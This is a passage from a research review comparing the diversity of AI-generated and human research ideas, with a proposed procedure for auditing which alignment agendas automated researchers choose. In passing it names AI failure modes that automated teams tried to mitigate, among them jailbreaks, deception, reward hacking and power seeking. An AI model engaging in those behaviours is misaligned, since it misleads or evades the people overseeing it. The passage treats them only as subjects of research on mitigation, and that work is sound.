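Both models reached all seven categories on both axes, so the share of categories reached would show no gap, but their normalized entropies for the reasons were only 0.658 and 0.683. On the reasons axis, the total variation distance from the human ideas was 0.382 for Qwen and 0.400 for DeepSeek, while the distance between the two models, calculated from the counts, was only 0.075. The two models, though from different companies, were therefore much more similar to each other than to people. Qwen was closer to the human distribution by total variation distance, but DeepSeek was closer by Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.167 against 0.179), so the choice of measure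 can change a close ranking.

The gap is much wider in machine learning than in the natural sciences.

| Measure | Machine learning: people | Machine learning: nine models | *Nature Communications*: people | *Nature Communications*: nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging as the reason | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% |
| Synthesis as the method | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% | 3.4% | 8.8–19.5% |
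| Entropy of reasons | 0.952 | 0.383–0.699 | 0.822 | 0.528–0.728 |
| Entropy of methods | 0.968 | 0.641–0.896 | 0.790 | 0.565–0.741 |
| Distance from people, reasons | | 0.447–0.683 | | 0.243–0.441 |
| Distance from people, methods | | 0.288–0.533 | | 0.140–0.278 |

The human papers in *Nature Communications* are themselves fairly concentrated. On the method axis, Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to them, with an entropy of 0.741 against the papers' 0.790 and a distance of 0.140. A combined figure for both fields makes the problem look more uniform across science than it is.

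The models might have missed other kinds of gap because they were given only abstracts. To test this, Chen, Zhao and Cohan had Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the full text of the earlier studies for 1,000 papers, write detailed summaries, and generate ideas from those summaries. Bridging rose from 45.6% to 55.1% of Qwen's ideas and from 48.9% to 52.1% of DeepSeek's. The entropy of the reasons fell from 0.669 to 0.623 for Qwen and barely changed for DeepSeek (0.706 to 0.701). Both models' ideas also moved further from the human distribution on both axes, as they did in a separate test with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

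The original prompt may also have encouraged synthesis, because it described the model as a scientist skilled at "synthesizing ideas". With more neutral wording, bridging fell from 49.7% to 44.9% of Qwen's ideas but rose from 52.2% to 54.5% of DeepSeek's. These changes are small compared with the gap, so the wording explains little of it.

### Integrate, replace and decouple

Because a label such as "synthesis" covers many kinds of work, Chen, Zhao and Cohan had a language model reduce each human, Qwen and DeepSeek idea to one sentence without technical details, then compared the main verbs. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the AI ideas and 2.35% of the human ones. For "unify", the figures were 8.2% and 1.9%. The human ideas more often proposed to "replace" something (9.13%, against 0.92% of AI ideas) or to "decouple" two things (2.33% against 0.21%).

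They also sorted the sentences into 30 clusters. Human ideas made up 83.3% of the cluster built around replacing and 85.4% of the one built around decoupling, but only a third of all the ideas analyzed. The bottlenecks named in these two clusters also tended to be more precise than those named in the clusters where AI ideas were most common. People typically identify one faulty part of an existing method and change it, whereas AI typically combines a popular technique with something related.

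However, vague writing doesn't explain the whole gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly better than the human ideas on both specificity and generic phrasing, but bridging still motivated 58.7% of its machine learning ideas.

In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in research agents. For each of 152 prominent machine learning studies, they gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general direction and the papers behind the study. In a manual check of 20 cases, 17 of the agent's ideas consisted mainly of elements combined from those papers, while none of the matching human ideas did. A language model then classified 78.4% of all the agent's ideas the same way. The researchers had noticed the pattern before they designed the check, and 20 cases is a small sample, but the contrast with the human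 ideas is large.

### How much of the pattern comes from the set-up?

In both studies, the AI worked from a short reading list. Chen, Zhao and Cohan's models had to base their ideas only on the listed papers, and connecting those papers is an obvious response to that task. The human researchers had also read other work, run failed experiments and talked to colleagues. The full-text test and the neutral prompt both kept the list, so neither can show how often the models would propose bridging without one.

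Zhong and colleagues provide a useful comparison because their agents searched a large collection of papers themselves. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote proposals about automated research with no assigned topic, the most common method was building benchmarks, which accounted for 27% of its method tags, compared with 7% in human papers from 2026. Most of those proposals would probably count as empirical mapping in Chen, Zhao and Cohan's taxonomy. The preference for synthesis may therefore depend partly on the reading list, while the tendency to overuse a particular approach seems more general.

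The software around a model also affects which types of ideas it produces. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, 21 of 24 ideas from a baseline system proposed a method, compared with 5 of 24 from The AI Scientist, an automated research system. Of The AI Scientist's ideas, 12 were labelled as studies and 8 as resources. The samples are small, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on claims that any one distribution is typical of "AI ideas".

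Each human idea in the comparison comes from a finished, published paper, and the researchers may have changed its stated motivation after seeing their results or the reviewers' comments. For example, a project that began as an attempt to join two literatures could end up as a paper about why one method fails. Each AI idea is a single attempt with no experiments or feedback. Comparing AI ideas with researchers' first drafts would be fairer and might show a smaller gap.

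Chen, Zhao and Cohan acknowledge much of this. They note that researchers rely on tacit expertise and failed attempts that a reading list leaves out, and that interactive or search-based systems might behave differently. The papers in their study are mostly from science and engineering, and their labels simplify ideas that combine several moves. Writing style may also cause errors, since a labeller may be more likely to choose "bridge" when a proposal repeatedly uses words like "integrate", even if the underlying work is ordinary.

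### Broad and narrow categories

A taxonomy with a few broad categories can make coverage look complete when it isn't. Zhong and colleagues tagged AI proposals and 1,136 human papers on automated research by task, method and combination of the two. They compared equal numbers of documents from DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents under several conditions, including one where the agents received no topic and another where they received topics and could consult other agents' earlier proposals.

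| Categories | Agents | Human categories reached | Human tag use missed | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | No topic | 34 of 200 | 49.7% | 0.717 |
| Tasks | Topic and earlier proposals | 155 of 200 | 5.5% | 0.499 |
| Methods | No topic | 91 of 268 | 25.3% | 0.659 |
| Methods | Topic and earlier proposals | 178 of 268 | 8.9% | 0.494 |
| Task and method together | No topic | 299 of 2,871 | 74.0% | 0.853 |
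| Task and method together | Topic and earlier proposals | 889 of 2,871 | 49.6% | 0.757 |

The "human tag use missed" column weights each category by how often people use it. When the agents had topics and earlier proposals to consult, they missed 45 of the 200 human tasks, but those tasks made up only 5.5% of human tag use. The distance was still 0.499 because the agents used the tasks in very different proportions than people did. They also missed about half of human tag use for combinations of task and method, although they covered most of the individual tasks and methods.

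Some of the agents' coverage came from having more tags. Their proposals averaged 2.81 task tags, compared with 1.71 for the human papers, and had twice as many task-method pairs. The distances for pairs also need a baseline. Many of the 2,871 pairs across the 1,136 papers are rare, so even two random halves of the human papers would differ considerably.

The number of categories matters less for a trend within one system. *Beneath the Diff* recalculates how much the diversity of an agent's edits fell during a run, and reports a drop in entropy of 0.42 with four categories, 0.58 with nine and 0.79 with seventeen. Much of that increase arises because the maximum possible entropy rises with the number of categories. As a share of the maximum, the drops are all between 0.26 and 0.30. Ten random regroupings of the seventeen categories into nine gave an average drop of 0.51, the same as with human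 labels.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) examines cases in which models repeatedly preferred a different research direction from the one a paper's authors recommended. Five categories were too few to capture all of these disagreements, because some pairs of directions fell into the same category.

Zhong and colleagues describe a case of this kind in language models that activate only some of their components at a time. On a device with little memory, fetching the missing components from storage is slow. A human-written paper and an AI-generated proposal both aim to reduce this delay. The paper's method retrains the model to reuse components already in memory. The proposal's method leaves the model unchanged and uses the topic of a prompt to predict which components to fetch early. A taxonomy of problems would count the two as one idea, although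 they require different experiments and could fail for different reasons.

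## How could coverage of AI alignment agendas be measured?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and avoid harmful outcomes. Its subjects range from training methods and tests for deception to mathematical theories of what an agent is. Several people have listed the field's agendas, and a researcher can use these lists as a starting point for taxonomy mapping. But the lists differ in how many agendas they contain, and each leaves out some kinds of work.

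### Lists and maps of the field

One approach is to group existing research with a clustering algorithm. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) embedded the titles and abstracts of preprints and of posts on the Alignment Forum, a curated site where much of the field publishes. They then divided these into five groups using k-means clustering, in which the researcher chooses the number of groups. They named the groups afterwards, based on the most prolific writers and most common words in each: agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment (systems such as language models that turn an input into an output), AI governance and value alignment.

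Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of five groups was partly subjective, and that articles with similar text may not share a method or an agenda. Five groups are also too few to audit agendas, because most recent work on language models would probably be grouped under tool alignment, whatever its aim.

An embedding map can also shift without any change in the research itself. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds that AI safety papers have moved closer to the average AI ethics paper over time, but warns that AI writing tools may have caused some of the recent movement by making scientific prose more uniform.

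The most detailed list, drawn up by hand, is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a project of the consultancy Arb Research. It covers work from December 2024 to November 2025 and sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 agendas, with about two hours' work on each. The team collected more than 3,000 candidate links, used language models to filter and provisionally sort them, and then reclassified them by hand. They also tried automated clustering and asked an AI to update the taxonomy from the papers, but neither worked well, according to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*.

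The review treats an agenda as a line of work that can span many papers and organisations and may be united by a method, an aim or a group of collaborators. This makes the list recognisable to people in the field, but leaves labellers without a single rule for deciding where a proposal belongs. The categories also change from year to year. The 2025 edition replaced the earlier main division between "control" and "understanding" with one between "black-box" and "white-box" work, depending on whether researchers look inside the model. It also split and merged many agendas.

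The review's website also classifies the agendas by the problem each would help solve. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. An automated researcher could therefore cover a third of the agendas while working on only one problem.

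*A genealogy of AI safety* traces 18 directions through 323 dated events, such as the founding of an organisation or the award of a grant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists what experts think the field should work on. Such a list can include topics nobody is studying, so it can reveal gaps in human research as well as in AI proposals.

| List or map | What it sorts | Who or what draws the boundaries | Categories |
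|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Forum posts and preprints | Clustering, with names added afterwards | 5 clusters |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | Papers and posts from one year | People, with help from language models | About 70 agendas |
| *A genealogy of AI safety* | Events since 2005 | One author | 18 directions |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Research priorities | Expert consensus | Three broad areas with subdivisions |

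The 2025 review is probably the best starting point for an audit of technical proposals because its categories are specific enough to identify a gap. But it deliberately omits policy, misuse and several other subjects, and its makers say that it mostly captures problems people can already write papers about. It also contains mistakes. One reader reported that three outputs listed under an agenda had invented titles, although the links were correct. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), initially left out one researcher's agenda and restored it after the researcher commented. An auditor should therefore settle on a version of the list before looking at any AI proposals, and ask specialists what is missing.

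### A procedure for an audit

An audit of which agendas an automated researcher chooses must leave the choice open, because if the prompt names an agenda, the result mostly reflects the prompt. The prompt could ask for a useful alignment project without naming a problem, a benchmark or any papers.

The auditor then has to decide what counts as one proposal. Agents that improve a method step by step may produce dozens of variants, and counting each one would exaggerate how popular their current agenda is. The auditor could count a new proposal only when the research question or the main mechanism changes, or count only the first idea from each fresh session.

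Many proposals fit several agendas. For example, a project that reads a model's internal activity to detect lying could belong to lie detection, concept monitoring or deception testing, which are separate entries in the 2025 review. The review also lets an item appear in more than one place. If the proposal gets full credit for all three, one idea covers three agendas. The auditor can avoid this by counting only primary labels and reporting coverage with secondary labels separately. Dividing the credit equally would also avoid it, but would give a passing connection as much weight as the main aim.

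An "unclassified" bin keeps the labeller from forcing unusual proposals into the nearest agenda. It should not count as an agenda reached, but its size should appear beside the coverage figure. If 30 of 100 proposals are unclassified, people need to read them, because they may be off topic or may point to an agenda missing from the list. Catch-all entries such as "other interpretability" and "other evals" in the 2025 review need similar care, because a proposal could match one without contributing to any particular agenda.

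The auditor should also report the results weighted by proposals, by experiments and by computing power. Proposals take almost no effort to generate, so the distributions of experiments and computing power better reflect which agendas a system pursues. A system that proposes work on eight agendas but uses 95% of its computing power on one pursues a much narrower research programme than it proposes.

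Coverage also depends on sample size. Excluding its section on companies, the 2025 review lists 74 agendas with counted outputs, which total 772. Drawing 100 items at random in proportion to those counts would reach about 47 of the 74 agendas on average, or 64%, and drawing 1,000 would reach nearly all of them. So a model that reaches 64% of the agendas with 100 proposals has done about as well as a random sample of the human work on the list.

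### Choosing a human baseline

Papers are the easiest human work to count, but the count depends on where the papers come from. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work as preprints, so a baseline made only of preprints would underrepresent theory. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, built by following citations from about 350 initial papers. Its author warns that the database favours the subjects of those initial papers and underrepresents blog posts.

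The outputs in the 2025 review are spread quite evenly across agendas, with a normalized entropy of 0.94, partly because its makers could split large agendas and merge small ones. They also moved agendas with no public output that year out of the main list, so the human outputs necessarily cover every agenda left in it.

Counting staff can give very different results from counting outputs. The review estimates that more than 500 full-time workers, mostly at AI companies, do "iterative alignment", or adjusting a model by optimising its outputs. Its two entries for this work, one for each stage of training, list only 18 outputs, or 2.3% of the total. Other entries, such as Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), also have a field for estimated staff, so an auditor could use them to build a rough baseline.

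Funding is distributed differently from research attention. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, received about 37 times the research attention that its roughly $1 million in recorded grants would predict, while governance received more funding than its publications would predict. These are one author's estimates, and grant records probably omit much of what companies spend on their own research. Still, they are a good reason not to treat any one distribution as the human baseline.

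A laboratory may want automated researchers to work on neglected agendas, in which case their proposals should not closely match current human work. The auditor could then combine the human and AI work and check whether the smallest agendas have grown.

### A worked example

Suppose an automated researcher writes 100 proposals, and a labeller sorts them into ten agendas with counts of 40, 25, 15, 10, 5, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The two agendas with no proposals are corrigibility and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents and goals are).

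The proposals cover eight of the ten agendas, so coverage is 80%. If an agenda needs at least three proposals to count, coverage is 60%. Normalized entropy is 0.68, and the total variation distance from an even split is 0.50.

Now suppose the auditor changes only the list of agendas. The auditor could split corrigibility into theory and practical tests, and give agents that modify themselves a separate agenda from the rest of agent foundations. The 2025 review makes similar distinctions. Alternatively, the auditor could merge the two empty agendas into one called "theory".

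| Measure | Original ten agendas | Both empty agendas split in two | Two empty agendas merged | Largest agenda split 20/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agendas reached | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 12 (67%) | 8 of 9 (89%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Agendas with at least three proposals | 60% | 50% | 67% | 64% |
| Normalized entropy | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Distance from an even split | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

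Coverage ranges from 67% to 89% for the same proposals. The last column is just as troubling, because dividing the most crowded agenda makes the proposals look more evenly spread. Someone who wanted a system to look broad could divide the agendas where it produces many proposals and merge those where it produces few or none. Publishing the results at two or three levels of detail would make this harder to hide.

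Distance from a human baseline is less sensitive to some of these changes. The table below compares the same 100 proposals with three invented human distributions over the original ten agendas.

| Human baseline | Share of each agenda (%) | Distance from the AI proposals | Human work in the two empty agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 20, 15, 15, 10, 10, 8, 7, 5, 6, 4 | 0.30 | 10% |
| Staff | 45, 20, 10, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.15 | 4% |
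| Funding | 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 10, 10, 5, 20, 10 | 0.50 | 30% |

Splitting or merging the two empty agendas changes nothing in this table, because their total human share stays the same and their AI share is still zero. Splitting an agenda that contains proposals can increase the distance, but only if the human and AI shares are divided differently among its parts. The choice of baseline matters much more, because the AI proposals look close to human work if the auditor counts staff but far from it if the auditor counts money.

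Coverage and entropy also depend on the weights used. Suppose the system tests proposals from only the four largest agendas, and spends 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% of its computing power on them. Weighting by computing power lowers coverage from 80% to 40% and normalized entropy from 0.68 to 0.38.

### What researchers have measured so far

No published audit seems to have examined automated alignment researchers across a full list of agendas. The closest studies measure the range of methods that agents tried on problems people chose for them.

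In the weak-to-strong experiment, Wen and colleagues measured the spread of methods in two teams of nine agents, one with starting directions and one without. For example, one agent was directed to use interpretability tools and another to think about reweighting the data. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven method families, such as self-training, data filtering and distillation, with an "other" family for the rest. At each step, the researchers computed the Shannon entropy of the families across the agents still working, leaving out late steps with fewer than five agents.

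The undirected agents converged on a few families, including self-training, while the directed agents stayed more spread out. The entropy measures how much the agents differ from each other at a given moment. It doesn't count how many families they have tried in total, so a team that moved together from one family to the next would score zero throughout. If each of nine agents has one current idea, the entropy can't exceed log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, which is below the 3.46 bits that eleven equally common families would give.

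During development, Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before the experiments began. The pool was heavily skewed towards directions such as self-training. More sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't eliminate it.

An agenda-level audit would not measure any of this spread, because weak-to-strong generalization is a single entry in the 2025 review, with four listed outputs. Both teams would therefore score one agenda out of 74, with an entropy of zero, even though one explored many more methods.

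Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give more detailed measurements in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a version of the ten-failure study described earlier. The ten teams proposed 1,601 methods in total. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten families, then computed the normalized entropy of the families over a moving window of 41 methods.

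On average, the normalized entropy stayed near 0.5 and declined slightly, but this varied by team. Most teams settled on one mechanism partway through, while those working on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) kept exploring until the end. Teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether different starting ideas would keep a team's methods varied. The teams worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests. Seven runs had no human idea, seven had one idea shared by the whole team, and seven gave each of the five agents a different idea. This time the window was 11 methods, sorted into eight families, with a maximum entropy of 3 bits.

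Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to about 1.3 equally common families.

This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong result, where different directions kept the agents from converging. The jailbreak experiment has the stronger design because it repeated each condition seven times. However, its teams received detailed proposals and explicit permission to abandon them, whereas the weak-to-strong agents received vague directions. The experiments also used different problems and models. It is not yet clear which of these differences matters, and neither experiment tested whether starting directions would spread agents across agendas.

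Pooling the ten failures also makes the agents look more varied than they were on most individual problems. Across all 1,601 methods, the main technique was supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) in 56%, preference optimisation in 28%, self-distillation in 14%, and model merging or reinforcement learning in the rest. The normalized entropy over these five techniques is 0.64. For power seeking alone, where 95% of methods used preference optimisation, it is at most 0.17. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes the agents as mostly converging on methods favoured in the research literature, which would explain why the dominant technique varied with the failure.

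In the same study, 28 researchers each chose from the ten failures the one they felt most confident they could reduce. They submitted 30 ideas: seven on jailbreaks, six on deception, five on reward hacking, four each on sycophancy and social bias, three on prompt injection and one on power seeking. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, with a normalized entropy of 0.80, and left out hallucination, privacy and concealed uncertainty. The agents covered all ten only because Chen and colleagues assigned a team to each.

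## Are AI research ideas less diverse than human ones?

In the largest direct comparison so far, AI research ideas were somewhat less diverse than human papers on the same subjects. The gap was small, and the comparison's design could explain much of it. Other studies suggest that the answer depends on the type of model, how much the ideas share a starting point, and whether the human ideas come from one person or many.

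### An early result about novelty

The best-known early study compared the novelty of AI and human ideas, not their diversity. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each on a choice of seven topics, such as bias, coding and mathematics. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote every idea in a uniform style, and 79 reviewers scored the ideas without knowing their source. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. In a 2025 follow-up, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises, experts carried out the same ideas. The AI advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished projects based on human ideas higher.

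Reviewers scored each proposal separately, so their scores don't show whether the AI ideas were more or less varied than the human ones. Si and colleagues reported a lack of diversity, but their evidence was that the agent kept repeating itself when it wrote thousands of ideas on one topic. They had no comparable figure for people, since each writer submitted a single idea. A researcher writing thousands of ideas about prompting methods might repeat herself just as often.

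Measuring the spread of the two sets of 49 ideas would not have answered the question either. The agent had removed near-duplicates from a large pool before ranking the rest, so its submissions were already filtered for diversity. The human writers had ten days, and 37 of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot. On average, the writers ranked their submissions in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. Si and colleagues were therefore comparing the best of a very large AI pool with fairly ordinary ideas from many people. That is a reasonable way to judge what an AI system can produce, but not how varied its ideas are.

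### The largest comparison

Tang and Yang compared range directly. They first grouped scientific papers into 155 research areas by the earlier work they cited, on the principle that papers that share many references address related problems. The areas include heavy-ion physics, offshore wind power and insurance claims. Within these areas, they selected 11,520 sets of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025. The titles and abstracts of these seed papers were the starting point for the AI ideas.

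Five agent frameworks, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps, then turned each set into ideas:

- The zero-shot baseline made a single request to the model.
- AI Scientist had the model criticise and revise its idea over five rounds.
- ResearchAgent developed a problem, then a method, then an experiment, and scored the candidates at each stage.
- Agent Laboratory staged a conversation between a model playing a postdoctoral researcher and one playing a PhD student.
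- Co-Scientist ran a tournament between competing hypotheses.

All the frameworks except the zero-shot baseline could also search for other papers available at the time. Every framework prompted the models for novelty, and Agent Laboratory prompted them for an idea "unlike anything seen before". Four open-weight models with 8 to 35 billion parameters generated ideas from all the seed sets. GPT-5.4 was given only a sample of sets from 2022 because of its cost.

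AI proposals look very different from published papers, so Tang and Yang used the same model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, to extract the research question and methods from each. They embedded only those extracts, which removes most of the differences in template and length.

The average cosine distance between ideas in the same area was 0.554 for AI, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for people. The AI ideas were less spread out than the human papers in 11 of the 12 broad fields, with gaps ranging from 0.023 in physics to 0.047 in engineering. They were slightly more spread out in mathematics.

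The AI ideas also stayed closer to their starting point. Tang and Yang averaged the embeddings of the five seed papers and measured the distance from that average to each new idea. The distance was 0.322 for the AI ideas and 0.410 for human papers that later cited at least one of the seeds. This gap appeared in all 12 fields.

In one set of examples, the seed papers were about models that learn from graphs (networks of linked items), and included one paper on random walks through a graph and another on a technique called polynomial attention. The zero-shot baseline produced "PolyWalker", ResearchAgent produced "PolyWalk-LR", Agent Laboratory produced "PolyDiff-GNN" and Co-Scientist produced "AdaptiveWalk-GNN". These are different methods, and a specialist might find one much more promising than the others. But all four stay close to the seed papers, recombining parts of them to solve the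 problem already posed in them.

The earlier finding that only 10.5% of the AI ideas contained a new question can't be compared with human work, because Tang and Yang give no equivalent figure for human papers, many of which also apply a new method to an old question. The figure is also uncertain. Three language models independently judged whether each idea contained a new question, and they disagreed on 26% of the ideas, well over twice the share judged to have one. The share of ideas with new questions was also much higher in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences.

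The table below shows the main results for each framework and model. The last two columns give the share of the following year's most frequent keywords that appeared in the AI ideas and in the human papers that cited the seeds.

| Source of ideas | Distance between ideas | Distance from seed papers | Keywords reached by AI | Keywords reached by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human papers** | 0.599 | 0.410 | | 36.5% |
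| **All AI ideas** | 0.554 | 0.322 | 28.5% | |
| Zero-shot baseline | 0.546 | 0.265 | 33.1% | 37.7% |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 | 32.8% | 36.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 | 23.4% | 33.6% |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 | 25.0% | 37.7% |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 0.562 | 0.314 | 25.9% | 39.1% |
| Hermes-4-14B | 0.553 | 0.318 | 30.2% | 34.3% |
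| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.545 | 0.337 | 36.3% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-35B-A3B | 0.572 | 0.319 | 26.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (2022 sample) | 0.518 | 0.289 | 7.3% | 14.2% |

Every framework and model scored below the human papers on every measure, so the result is unlikely to come from one badly designed system. More elaborate frameworks increased the distance between ideas only slightly. They increased the distance from the seed papers more, and Agent Laboratory nearly matched the human papers on that measure.

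However, Agent Laboratory's ideas were also the closest to each other of any framework's. Its prompt may explain both results, because it requires each plan to specify "what machine learning models to use", whatever the field. Adding a neural network to a plan about parasites or forest governance would move it away from its seed papers and towards other plans with the same addition. This is a guess, since Tang and Yang didn't test the prompt separately, but it shows why distance from a starting point is not by itself a sign of wide exploration.

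Concentration might matter less if the AI ideas were clustered in unusually fruitful parts of each field. To check, Tang and Yang averaged the citation scores, adjusted for area and year, of the 20 human papers nearest to each AI idea. The average was 0.387, compared with 0.492 for the human papers that cited the seeds. But neighbours' citations only weakly predict a paper's own, with a correlation of 0.155 among human papers.

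### Problems with the human baselines

In the main diversity comparison, the human papers are the seed papers, and each AI idea draws on five of them. Blending papers tends to reduce spread, just as the average heights of groups of five people vary less than individual heights.

As a rough calculation, suppose the embedding of every AI idea were the exact average of five papers chosen at random from its area. With a mean distance of 0.599 between papers, the mean distance between ideas would be only 0.23. The observed figure for AI ideas is 0.554, so they are clearly not plain averages. But very little blending could produce the observed gap. If each idea took 91% of its embedding from one paper and split the remaining 9% equally among the other four, the mean distance would fall from 0.599 to 0.554.

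The papers in a real seed set are more alike than random ones, so blending them has a weaker effect. With an average similarity of 0.6 within each set, the main paper's share would have to drop to about 86% to produce the same gap. Embeddings of new ideas aren't weighted averages of their sources, so neither percentage should be taken literally. Still, the gap is small enough that the design could have produced all of it.

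Human papers also blend earlier work, usually from far more than five sources. The comparison is flawed because it sets ideas derived from a group of papers against that same group. A better baseline would be the later papers that cited the seeds, which Tang and Yang already used for their other measures. The spread of those papers within each area would show whether human follow-up work also clusters together.

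The distance from the seed papers has a different weakness. The AI systems had to build on all five papers, whereas a human paper qualified by citing any one of them, perhaps for a single technique or in a passing remark. Such a paper need not be close to the average of the five. People may well move further from their reading than models do, but the difference between 0.322 and 0.410 also reflects the human papers' looser connection to the seed papers.

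The keyword comparison depends on how many ideas are in the pool. Tang and Yang combined the keywords from all the ideas in a group and counted how many of the following year's frequent keywords appeared at least once. The human baseline is 14.2% for GPT-5.4 and between 34.3% and 39.1% for the other four models. The human researchers who followed up the 2022 papers were presumably no less up to date than the rest, but there were fewer papers to collect keywords from because GPT-5.4 had only 2,400 runs, while each of the other models had 57,600.

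GPT-5.4's 7.3% and Llama-3.1-8B's 36.3% aren't directly comparable, because Llama had 24 times as many runs. GPT-5.4 reached about half as many keywords as its human baseline, and Llama reached 93% as many as its own. Even these ratios are hard to interpret. Each extra document adds fewer new keywords as a pool grows, so a ratio can change with the sizes of the two pools even if the ideas are of the same kind. Tang and Yang found that AI ideas and human papers had almost the same number of keywords each, about 11.8, but this doesn't correct for one pool containing more documents than the other.

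At least one bias favored the models. They could search only for papers available at the time, but they may have learned about later research during training. That should have helped them match the following year's keywords, yet they still matched fewer than people did.

The evidence that AI ideas are more concentrated is consistent but not strong. The reported 95% confidence interval for the gap in diversity, 0.042 to 0.049, is very narrow, but it covers only sampling uncertainty and would be just as narrow if blending had caused the entire gap.

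### Hypotheses from scientists' own puzzles

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, gave models a starting point much closer to the one human researchers had. They collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, mostly in biology and medicine, with some in chemistry and the social sciences. They then used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract each preprint's hypotheses, the puzzle those hypotheses were meant to solve, and the background facts needed to understand it.

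Their example is about microfinance, where lenders often make borrowers in a group responsible for each other's loans. The puzzle is why people repay these loans more reliably than similar borrowers repay individual ones. The human hypothesis is that group members monitor and pressure each other. A model would be given the puzzle and the background, and have to propose its own explanation.

This only works if the puzzle doesn't reveal the answer. Bao and colleagues therefore discarded any case in which a sentence of the puzzle or background had a cosine similarity above 0.82 with the human hypothesis. They chose that threshold because it detected 95% of the 20,000 paraphrases they generated from 1,000 hypotheses. In a survey, 99.7% of the papers' authors who responded were satisfied with the summary of their puzzle and its background.

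The study included 26 models from eight companies. Nineteen were non-reasoning models, which answer directly, and five were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The other two were "deep research" systems, which search the web as they reason.

For the same paper, the non-reasoning models proposed very similar hypotheses, which were more like each other than any model's were like the human authors'. The reasoning models differed from the non-reasoning models, from people and from one another. Bao and colleagues found no sign that models from the same company were especially alike, so the similarity among non-reasoning models seems to be industry-wide.

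A second analysis measured how widely each group's hypotheses ranged. It treated each hypothesis as a step away from its puzzle, so that hypotheses about unrelated subjects could be compared by the direction and size of their steps. The researchers then used t-SNE, a technique for mapping high-dimensional data, to reduce the steps to two or three dimensions, and calculated how far they spread along each one. Reasoning models covered a significantly wider region than non-reasoning models, and a different mapping technique gave the same result. Such maps generally keep neighbours together but can distort larger distances, so the direct comparison of similarities is better evidence.

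Bao and colleagues state that they can draw no robust conclusion from comparing the diversity of reasoning models with that of human scientists. A test that finds no difference may be too imprecise to detect one, so the study doesn't show that the two are equally diverse. The reasoning models' hypotheses were also incomplete despite their greater spread, since every model was less likely than people to propose that an effect was absent.

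Each puzzle has up to 26 AI sources but only one team of human authors. For the puzzle about joint-liability loans, for example, the data can show how much models disagree with each other and how much they differ from one group of economists, but not how much 26 groups of economists would disagree with each other. Since the preprints all date from after 2023, some of the human authors may also have used AI to develop their hypotheses, which would make the human hypotheses more similar to the AI ones.

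### A society of 936 agents

In November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported on *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study of AI agents in 35 laboratories. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, credits the paper to Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, people ran all 35 laboratories and supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents produced 936 studies, most of which trained or examined fairly small language models.

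The study's agents completed whole projects, while most other comparisons cover only proposals. Two Gemini models judged 202 agent papers and 202 matched human preprints from the same months, without seeing the authors' names. The agent papers scored about two points higher out of ten for rigour, but 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance.

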